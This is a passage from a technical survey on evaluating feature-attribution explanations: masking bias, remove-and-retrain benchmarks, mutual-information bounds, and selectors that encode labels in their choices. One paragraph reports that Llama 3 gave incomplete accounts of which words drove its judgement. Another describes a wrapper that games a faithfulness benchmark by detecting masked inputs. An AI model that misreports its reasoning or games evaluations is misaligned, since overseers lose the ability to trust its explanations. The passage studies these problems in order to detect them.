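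The bias also affects explanations that rely on masking. LIME, for example, runs a classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with one weight per patch. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight masking colours. For the ResNet, the top patches under two different colours agreed little more than random patches would. One common way to test an explanation is to remove its top patches and count how often the prediction changes. On this test, random explanations did about as well as LIME's explanations of the ResNet.

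Other popular fillers are noise, random colours and a blurred copy of the hidden region, but Jain and colleagues see no clear reason to treat any of them as absence. A vision transformer needs no filler, because it processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. A ResNet cannot do this because its filters slide across a complete grid. The transformer kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the image were left out, and it did not drift towards unrelated classes.

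*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to hide words from the language models BERT and RoBERTa: blocking the model's attention to the words, replacing them with a special mask symbol, deleting them, setting their internal representations to zero, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes. Each method hid the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

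Blocking attention and using the mask symbol lowered accuracy the least. On film reviews, zeroing lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Plausible substitutes produce the most natural text, but they often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for familiarity, which may fail for plausible substitutes because a substitute word, unlike a blank, can add evidence for the wrong class.

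The choice of mask is still unsettled in medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tests explanations of breast MRI scans by masking with black, white, each image's minimum intensity or blocked attention. Its black and white values are ten standard deviations from the average, beyond anything in the test images. Masked images can also produce confident predictions that their content doesn't support, like the black cat in the previous section. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that completely black inputs can be enough for high confidence.

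### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). An explanation method scores every pixel in the training and test images. The benchmark replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The method is rated better when accuracy is lower, because the pixels it scored highest held more information that the network could not get from the rest.

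A test of the idea used artificial data in which each input had 16 entries, only four of which depended on the class. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 uninformative entries first. Without retraining, removing those entries quickly lowered accuracy, because the model had used them to cancel noise shared by all 16. This made the wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the entries were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

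The full benchmark covered 18 methods and three image collections, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered datasets. Several standard methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than removing pixels at random. Integrated Gradients adds up a pixel's influence on the output as the image brightens from black to its full colours. Two methods that combine scores from noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance.

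A reasonable method could do worse than chance because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues point out. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another cause, which is pixels with negative scores. Suppose a classifier treats wheels as evidence for trucks and against cars, although both have them. Removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the wheels from the trucks but leaves them on the cars. In the altered data, only cars have wheels, and the retrained network learns this. Cai and colleagues prove that removal makes such shared features more informative than they were in the original data.

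They propose keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. They also use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes the method about 100 times faster. Integrated Gradients ranked first on three small datasets, as they had expected from theory, but did no better than random on one ImageNet transformer. Retraining the final layer also reintroduces encoding, because that layer can learn a selector's code as easily as a whole network can.

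### When the mask gives away the class

A test that removes features can have a similar leak even when the selector picks informative features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation selects the object. ROAR paints over it, and the retrained network infers the class from the position of the paint. Accuracy stays high, so a correct explanation gets a bad score.

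They split the information that a retrained network can use into three terms. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the hidden pixels have new values:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the benchmark should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

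Suppose the background in the left-or-right example is uninformative. The remaining pixels then add 0 bits, and the mask's shape adds 1 bit. If the masked area is painted grey, the image shows exactly where the mask was, so the last term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the new pixels blend in perfectly, the mask can't be inferred from the altered image, so the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0, which is correct because the object is gone.

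The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the masks alone, without pixel values. With one method's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where missing pixels touch, it solves for their values together. It then adds a little noise.

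A benchmark ought to rank methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, but 0.61 with the neighbour averages. Retraining also made less difference to the rankings with these averages, so ROAD leaves it out and evaluates one method in 33 seconds instead of 3,903. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the technique works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

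More consistent rankings can still be wrong. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of pixel scores from explanation methods before running the benchmarks. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

The reason seems to be the shape of the mask. On photographs of birds, models retrained with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71% accuracy, while models retrained with a single random rectangle of the same area removed reached 28%. Neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole, and blurred maps produce larger holes. A good score may therefore reflect the shape of the removed region more than the quality of the explanation.

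Tests for language models have a related problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that standard faithfulness scores can penalize a method merely because its attributions lead the test to remove a different amount of information. It corrects for the expected information loss before comparing methods.

### Training on random masks

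ROAR requires training new networks for every explanation method. Hase and colleagues instead train the original model to handle masked inputs. Each training batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only a random 5% to 50% of its words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of hiding words hardly mattered any more. Jain and colleagues got a similar improvement for the ResNet by training it with half of the patches missing.

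Hase and colleagues argue that this matters because a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. Their experiments also show that unfamiliar inputs can make explanations look too good. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a random search found small sets of words on which the ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. The model trained on masked inputs was 15.4 points less confident on the best sets the search found for it. This measure changed much less on the other datasets.

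Like the surrogate of Frye and colleagues, a model trained on random masks cannot learn a code. With enough data, its output approaches the probability of the class given the visible part of the input. EVAL-X relies on the same principle but trains a separate model for evaluation.

But a selector's masks are not random. A compact mask shaped like a bird almost never occurs among random masks, so it may still be unfamiliar to a model trained on them. Training on the selector's own masks would make them familiar, but their shape would still contain information about the class, which the model could then learn to use.

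Some missingness bias can be removed without retraining the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its class scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected scores for a masked input match the model's prediction for the complete input. For two classes, this requires fitting six numbers. On eight medical datasets, the correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked better for brain scans. XGBoost, a decision-tree program, has built-in support for missing values, but using that support made the bias worse on two datasets.

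The bias measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. A model that ignored its input and guessed classes at the right frequencies would have no bias, so low bias does not show that the model uses the visible part of the input. The correction also improved accuracy at every level of masking, which is better evidence that the model does.

### How much detail masked queries can support

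Methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP work out an explanation from a limited number of masked queries. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat these queries as messages over a noisy line and ask how detailed the explanation can be. They divide an input into $d$ segments and assume that only $k$ of them matter. Each query shows some segments and hides the rest, and the model's answer is

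$$Y = z^{\top}\Phi + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ has a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each hidden one, $\Phi$ contains the segments' weights, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Finding which $k$ of the $d$ segments matter means picking one of $\binom{d}{k}$ equally likely sets. For 2 segments out of 12 there are 66 sets, so the explanation contains $\log_2 66 \approx 6$ bits.

The capacity $C_Q$ is the most information that one answer can give about the weights, under the best way of choosing masks. Their main theorem states that if an explanation needs more bits per query than this, then with $T$ queries

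$$\frac{1}{T}\log_2\binom{d}{k} > C_Q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}(\text{wrong set}) \geq 1 - e^{-AT}$$

for some positive constant $A$. More computing power does not help, and neither does choosing each mask in light of earlier answers. For a given number of queries, there is therefore a critical resolution, the largest $d$ for which the explanation still fits within the capacity. A second theorem states that below capacity, an exhaustive search over all sets finds the right one with a probability that approaches 1 as $T$ grows.

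Identifying the segments that matter takes more bits when segments are finer, mainly because more of them matter. Suppose a face covers 5% of a photograph. With 60 segments, 3 belong to the face, and identifying them takes 15 bits. With 10,000 segments, 500 belong to it, and identifying them takes about 2,860 bits, or 3.6 bits from each of 800 queries. If only 3 of the 10,000 segments mattered, 37 bits would be enough.

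The theorems assume that each answer depends only on the weights, the current mask and fresh noise. But an ordinary network always gives the same answer for the same masked input, so most of the "noise" is whatever a weighted sum fails to capture. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this misfit as random and say this gives a lower bound on capacity, but an impossibility proof requires an upper bound. The limit is therefore more convincing for methods that treat misfit as noise, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, than for methods in general.

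The second theorem has a different weakness, because the capacity includes information about how large the weights are. In the main simulation, two of 12 segments have weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A query that hides nothing then gives 3.8 bits about the weights but none about which segments they belong to. No query can give more than 2 bits about which segments have the weights, since that information depends only on whether each of the two is visible. Staying below capacity therefore doesn't guarantee finding the right set.

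In that simulation, the success rate of exhaustive search rose sharply at around the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6 bits. The regression methods behind LIME and Kernel SHAP needed more queries. Karakaya and Ercetin also ran a test on a photograph of an astronaut, replacing the neural network with a formula that adds up the brightness of the visible part of the face, plus noise. With 300 queries, the recovered explanation matched the face well when there were far fewer than 150 segments, but the match collapsed as the number of segments approached 300. This result alone does not demonstrate an information limit, because they recovered the explanation by regression, which generally becomes unstable when there are nearly as many unknowns as measurements. In a second sweep, which compared the bits needed with the estimated information from the queries, the match deteriorated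 once the bits needed exceeded that estimate.

They also simulated a noise-free model in which pairs of segments interact. When the interactions were strong, both regression methods kept picking wrong sets, because no weighted sum can represent such a model.

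## Learning to Explain: a mutual-information bound from a trained predictor

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduces L2X, which trains one selector for a whole dataset, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP start over for every input. L2X looks for the selector whose chosen features have the highest mutual information with the class. It trains a second network, the predictor, on those features, and the predictor's performance gives a lower bound on that mutual information.

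### A bound that holds for any predictor

Let $Y$ be the class, $S$ the positions that the selector picks, and $X_S$ its message, meaning the selected values together with their positions. The information in the message is

$$I(Y; X_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)$$

The first term is easy to get from the class frequencies. The second depends on the true probability of each class given the message, $p(Y \mid X_S)$, which nobody knows. Suppose we use some predictor $q$ in its place. The predictor's average log loss (the same cross-entropy as in SAGE) splits into two parts:

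$$-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S)] = H(Y \mid X_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The log loss is therefore at least $H(Y \mid X_S)$, and

$$I(Y; X_S) \;\geq\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S)]$$

A poor predictor makes this bound loose but never false. With two balanced classes, a predictor that is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.47 bits, so the message contains at least 0.53 bits of information about the class. If the same predictor overconfidently gave its answers a probability of 0.99 instead, its log loss would be 0.68 bits and the bound would fall to 0.32 bits.

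Estimating the bound requires only a test set. We run the selector on each input, pass the result to the predictor, and average the log loss. We don't need to know how the hidden part of an input varies. If the predictor's probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, no single loss exceeds 6.64 bits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) applies a standard confidence interval to log loss. For losses bounded this way, the interval puts the average over 10,000 new inputs within 0.09 bits of its true value with 95% confidence.

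Chen and colleagues want to explain a model, so their $Y$ is the label the model assigns. Puli and colleagues point out that the same methods explain the data if $Y$ is the true class. The bound holds for either choice of $Y$.

### Training the selector and the predictor together

The L2X selector is a network that scores each feature. In principle, it draws $k$ features at random according to their scores, sets the rest of the input to zero, and passes the result to the predictor. Training adjusts both networks to lower the predictor's log loss.

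Selection is all or nothing, so a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the scores during training. L2X therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the log scores and converts them into weights, with one weight near 1 and the others near 0. L2X does this $k$ times and multiplies each feature by the largest weight it received. These weights change smoothly with the scores. After training, L2X picks the $k$ features with the highest scores, which takes a single pass through the network.

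Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews, using a network that classified them as favourable or unfavourable with 90% accuracy. L2X picked ten words from each review. With all other words set to zero, the network gave the same label for 90.8% of reviews. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the full reviews. When L2X picked one sentence per review for a different network, that network gave the same label 84.9% of the time, and workers agreed with it 77.4% of the time. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, four of an image's 49 patches were enough to reproduce the network's label 95.8% of the time.

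Neither the original network nor the workers had trained alongside the selector, so they could not have learned a code from it. But both tests have weaknesses. A review with all but ten words set to zero is off-distribution, and a classifier's predictions on such inputs are easy to manipulate. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects masked texts and changes the predictions only for those. For one explanation method, the wrapper raised a standard score, the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing accuracy on complete reviews. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

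The workers' result is better evidence that the selected words mean something to a reader. It may still overstate the selector's quality, because the selector takes the whole review as input and can leave out whatever contradicts the label. A review that praises the acting and condemns everything else contains ten favourable words and ten unfavourable ones, and the selector can pick whichever ten match the label.

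### A digit from a single pixel

The bound applies to the message, which includes the choice of positions. L2X's selector receives the entire input, so it can encode the class in that choice, as with the patches of sea and sky. Joint training makes this more likely because the predictor adapts to any code that lowers the loss.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* demonstrates the problem on images of all ten handwritten digits. With a limit of one pixel out of 784, L2X's predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw full images. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, implies that the selected pixel's position and brightness together contain at least 2.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. This figure is correct, but nearly all of the information comes from the choice of position, which can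 convey up to 9.6 bits, rather than from the pixel's brightness.

A code can also represent uncertainty about the class. There are more than 300,000 ways to show at most two of 784 pixels, and each can stand for a different set of class probabilities. Jethani and colleagues use this to extend their result from noise-free classes to noisy ones.

The theory in *Learning to Explain* doesn't account for the problem because it treats $p(Y \mid x_S)$ as the same for every selector. Its main theorem states that the best selector picks, for each input, the set $S$ with the highest expected $\log p(Y \mid x_S)$. If $p$ is the probability of $Y$ given only that the input contains those values, it doesn't depend on the selector. But mutual information with the message uses the probability of $Y$ given the message, which depends on how the selector chooses. If selectors could show only uninformative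 patches of sea or sky, they would all be equally good under the theorem, although choosing at random conveys nothing about $Y$ and using the choice to encode $Y$ conveys a full bit.

Joint training can also hide relevant features. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. When it is abnormal, a heart scan is the most useful further evidence, and when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the right image and omit the troponin value, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin is abnormal. They prove that this omission improves the joint training objective when there is a penalty for each selected feature. In artificial data where the sign of one entry determined which other entries mattered, L2X selected that entry for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on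 the dataset. INVASE, a similar method that uses a penalty instead of a fixed number of features, selected it for 38% to 47%.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues measure how informative the selected values are without the code by training a predictor, EVAL-X, on random masks. These masks show each entry with probability 0.5, so they cannot carry a code. With EVAL-X as the predictor, accuracy from the single pixels L2X selects fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing.

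Their own selection method, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. Its predictor trains only on randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to pick features on which this predictor does well. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, the two cannot learn to encode the label in the choice of features. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, while INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. A version of REAL-X with joint training fell from 92.8% to 56.9%, so the separate predictor accounts for most of the improvement.

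When recognizing an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods had accuracies of at least 73% with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the methods by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. Across 50 X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57.

The image comparison was harsh on L2X because, for each method, Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept accuracy within five points of a network given full images, a rule that favours settings in which a method encodes. The experiment proves that L2X can encode almost everything, but not that the ten words it selected from each film review were a code.

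EVAL-X's accuracy depends on how well it was trained. For artificial data with 11 entries, Jethani and colleagues checked it against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset. EVAL-X slightly underestimated performance throughout and always ranked REAL-X first, although on one dataset it reversed the order of the two lowest methods. No such check is possible for images with 784 pixels. Random masks of these images nearly always show between 350 and 434 pixels, so EVAL-X was effectively never trained on an image with a single visible pixel. The drop to 11.4% is large enough to leave little doubt about encoding, but the exact figure is an extrapolation.

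Even a perfect EVAL-X would not give a lower bound on the information in a feature's presence. In the three-coin example, the coin that the encoding selector shows provides 0.12 bits by its presence, and the message provides 0.53. A perfect EVAL-X predictor, scored by log loss, would give the selector a score of 0.36 bits. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the class that the visible coin indicates, which is correct for a coin shown without regard to the others. But the selector shows each coin only when the class depends on it, so the coin indicates the right class 90% of the time, which raises the score above 0.12 bits.

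The effect is more extreme when the score is accuracy. Hsia and colleagues describe two simple encoding schemes that get optimal EVAL-X results, while Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. Both can be true because Hsia and colleagues measure accuracy and a related ranking score, while Puli and colleagues use log loss. Suppose that every review contains some word that raises the probability of its class to 0.51. A selector that always shows this word would have an EVAL-X accuracy of 100%, but its average precision would be 0.51, which guarantees only 0.0003 bits.

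### Detecting a code

The definition of encoding by Puli and colleagues can be written as a failure of independence. For a set of positions $v$, let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector picks exactly $v$, and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some share of its messages $(v, a)$,

$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid X_v = a$$

That is, the choice of $v$ gives information about the class beyond what the values $a$ give. Their measure of this extra information, ENCODE-METER, is the average of $I(E_v; Y \mid X_v = a)$ over the selector's messages.

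They call an evaluation a weak detector if selectors with the best possible score never encode, and a strong detector if every selector that encodes scores below every selector that doesn't. ROAR is neither. The same is true of FRESH, which they treat as a variant that deletes the selected part where ROAR masks it. EVAL-X with log loss is a weak detector. To get a strong one, they subtract a penalty:

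$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot \text{ENCODE-METER}$$

The test used composite images with two coloured patches and two animal photographs. If the colour was blue, the class depended on whether the upper animal was a dog, and if it was red, on whether the lower animal was a dog. Guessing gives a score of −0.69 (in natural logarithms, where one bit is 0.69).

| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
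|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that matters | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that matters | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the likely class | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the class | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X scores two of the three encoding selectors higher than the selector that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selectors below −0.69, and a selector without encoding cannot score that low if the estimates are accurate.

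REAL-X failed this test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it showed only the animal that mattered, for every image in the dataset. On simulated data, with a limit of one entry, it made the corresponding choice for at least 80% of inputs. Training the predictor on random masks prevents arbitrary codes, but it does not stop a selector from using a hidden value to choose what to show.

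Language models can do the same when they explain themselves. Puli and colleagues gave short reviews to Llama 3, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either confirmed the order of the adjectives or said to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words it had based its choice on. For more than 70% of reviews, it picked the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold.

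STRIPE-X is still a diagnostic without a guarantee. It relies on several learned models, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these models can distort the score. In one earlier experiment with retinal images, small selections scored higher than the complete input. The $\alpha$ their theorem requires can also depend on which two selectors are being compared. With $\alpha = 20$, the value they used, a selector whose choices add less than about 0.05 bits could still outrank one that does not encode.

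### Why the limits on measuring information hardly matter for labels

Mutual information has a reputation for being impossible to measure from samples. McAllester and Stratos prove that a method which gives a valid lower bound with 99% confidence for every possible distribution will, with probability at least 0.96, report no more than

$$2 \ln N + 5$$

from $N$ samples, where $N$ is at least 50. The unit is nats, each worth 1.44 bits.

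The proof considers a distribution whose outcomes are so varied that no two of $N$ samples coincide. These samples look just like draws from a smaller distribution with a few times $N^2$ equally likely outcomes. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, and the smaller distribution's entropy is only about $2 \ln N$ plus a constant, so a bound that is valid for both distributions can't exceed that value.

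For 10,000 samples the ceiling is 34 bits, and for 50 samples it is 18. A label with two classes has at most one bit of entropy, and even one with 1,000 classes has at most 10, so the ceiling doesn't limit the bound for such labels. It matters when both variables have high entropy. McAllester and Stratos estimate that related news articles share about 120 bits. Certifying this without assumptions would take about $10^{17}$ pairs of articles. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that, in general, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

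For articles, McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating two entropies by log loss and subtracting the second from the first. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, because each estimate may be too high. When the target is a label, the first entropy comes from the class frequencies, and only the second needs a predictor. Overestimating the second can only lower the difference, so the same subtraction gives a valid lower bound in L2X.

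In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) extend the limit to a wider family of information measures. They recommend bounded measures, such as total variation, because these need far fewer samples. With a two-class label, ordinary mutual information is already bounded by one bit.

### Information that a given predictor can use

A low bound can mean that the message contains little information, or that the predictor failed to extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the predictor part of the definition. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones, the usable information that $X$ contains about $Y$ is

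$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where each term is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach, without $X$ and with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Their main example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption therefore increases usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about networks, whose internal representations may encode a class in a form no linear predictor can use. When the class depends on whether two coins differ, the coins together provide 1 bit of information about it, but a linear predictor can use none of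 that bit.

Usable information can be estimated from a sample $D$ by fitting the best predictor in the family to it. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the error is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_{|D|}(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the log probabilities, and $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. For simple families, both terms shrink as the sample grows. For a large neural network, the Rademacher term can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Testing one trained predictor on new data avoids that term but bounds the information only from below.

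Neither approach solves the encoding problem. Restricting $\mathcal{V}$ limits what the reader can work out, but a code such as "sea means boat" is still easy to read. Excluding codes requires restricting the selector.

### Choosing the next question from the answers so far

Information Pursuit does so by hiding the input from the selector. It starts with a list of questions about an input, such as the colour of a bird's head or the brightness of the pixels in a patch. It asks one question at a time, always the one with the most mutual information with the class given the answers so far:

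$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q}\; I\big(q(X); Y \mid \text{answers to } q_1, \dots, q_k\big)$$

Information Pursuit stops when no remaining question would add much information. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* that the original version estimates this information by repeatedly sampling from a generative model of all the answers. For handwritten digits with 3×3-pixel patches, that would take weeks.

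Their variational version, V-IP, replaces the generative model with two networks. Given a random set of questions and answers, a querier picks one more question, and a classifier predicts the class from all the answers, including the new one. Training minimizes the classifier's log loss. By the same decomposition as in L2X, this loss is lowest when the classifier gives the true class probabilities and the querier picks the most informative question. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that an optimal querier therefore selects the same questions as Information Pursuit. In their experiments, V-IP was 10 to 100 times faster, with competitive accuracy.

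V-IP also has an advantage over L2X that follows from the definition of encoding. The querier receives only the answers so far, so the revealed values fully determine which questions it asks. If the decision to stop also depends only on those answers, the choice of questions adds no information beyond the values themselves. The classifier's log loss on new data then gives a valid lower bound on the quantity a reader of the explanation cares about, even if both networks are poorly trained.

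The bound doesn't guarantee the quality of the questions. The optimality proof applies to the best possible function, which real networks only approximate. The proof also assumes that the full list of questions is sufficient to determine the class probabilities. Even perfect Information Pursuit can fail because it looks only one question ahead. If the class depends on whether two coins differ, neither coin is informative by itself, so the procedure stops before asking anything.

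The answers must also come from the part of the input that they describe. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) uses GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to answer them. CLIP takes the whole image as input, so it might report webbed feet because the rest of the image looks like a duck, even if the feet are under water. The bound would then apply to CLIP's answers instead of the bird's visible features.

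Selecting features without seeing the whole input makes explanations longer. A selector that sees a complete photograph can immediately pick out a small boat in one corner, but a querier may have to uncover many patches of empty water before finding it, and all of those patches become part of the explanation.

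## Games between a feature selector and a classifier, before there were bounds

Information Pursuit prevents encoding by hiding most of the input from the selector. Another line of work gives the selector the whole input and adds an opponent that benefits when the selector uses a code. This work grew out of text classifiers from 2016 that had no opponent. Later designs differ mainly in what the opponent may do.

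### A selector and a classifier on the same side

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector picks words from a review, and a classifier predicts the review's rating from those words alone. They called the selected words a *rationale*. The training data contain no rationales, only ratings, and both networks minimize the same cost:

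$$(\text{predicted rating} - \text{true rating})^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the selector shows word $t$ and 0 if it hides it. The second term penalizes each word shown. The third penalizes each switch between shown and hidden words, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as with the full text while usually showing at most 30% of it.

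The main test used 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. About 1,000 of the reviews also have labels marking which sentences discuss which aspect. When the selector selected 14% of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a model that used attention weights and 38.3% for a linear classifier.

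This test checks whether the words are on the right topic, which is easier than checking whether they bear on the rating. Yu, Chang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) that this kind of cooperation allows the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. For example, it could show the first word of every favourable review and the last word of every unfavourable one.

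They found signs of such a code when they retrained the model of Lei and colleagues on short texts about appearance, with a strict limit on how much text it could select. The selector tended to pick colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these texts begin by describing the colour, so the networks could have assigned some colours to each class. The classifier's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. These results suggest a code but don't prove one, because some colours may really go with better ratings. The test based on labelled sentences would not have detected a code, since colour words do belong to sentences about appearance.

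### An adversary that reads the leftover text

Yu and colleagues added a third network, which tries to predict the class from the words that the selector left out. If the selector shows only the first or last word, nearly the whole review is left over, and the third network can classify it easily. The selector should therefore leave little useful text behind. Let $R$ be the selected text and $R^c$ the rest. The requirement is

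$$H(Y \mid R^c) \;\geq\; H(Y \mid R) + h$$

so the class must be more uncertain given the leftover text than given the selected text, by a margin of at least $h$. In training, the selector minimizes

$$L + \lambda \max\{L - L^c + h,\; 0\}$$

plus penalties for showing too many words or too many separate pieces. $L$ is the log loss of the classifier that reads the selected text, and $L^c$ is that of the adversary.

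The adversary made the most difference when the selector could most easily use a code. In one version, a separate network predicted the class from the full review and passed its prediction to the selector. With 10% of the words shown, accuracy was 87.1%, almost the same as with the full text, but only 68.4% of the selected words came from the right sentences. Adding the adversary raised that share to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by only one point.

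The leftover text still contained a good deal of evidence. On the short texts about appearance, the adversary reduced the accuracy of a classifier that read the leftovers from 85.8% to 73.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Two human readers who saw only the leftovers guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original model's leftovers.

This adversary also tends to make explanations longer. If a review praises a beer's appearance in three sentences, any one of them might be enough to explain the rating, but the selector has to show all three to keep them from the adversary.

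Yu and colleagues prove that any way of selecting text that is sufficient for classification, satisfies the inequality above and stays within the length limits will minimize their objective. The theorem does not imply that the selected text is informative, and Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with four film reviews in which the word "The" signals negation. A minimal version looks like this:

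| Review | Class | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was very good | favourable | good | The film was very |
| The film was not bad | favourable | The, bad | film was not |
| The film was very bad | unfavourable | bad | The film was very |
| The film was not good | unfavourable | The, good | film was not |

The selector shows "The" exactly when it hides a "not". A classifier that knows this rule reverses the meaning of the adjective whenever it sees "The", and is always right. The adversary can do no better than chance, because each leftover text occurs once in each class. Yet "good" appears in one favourable and one unfavourable review, and so does "bad". Adding "The" does not change this, because every review contains it. Every selected feature therefore has a precision of 0.5 and gives 0 bits of information about the class.

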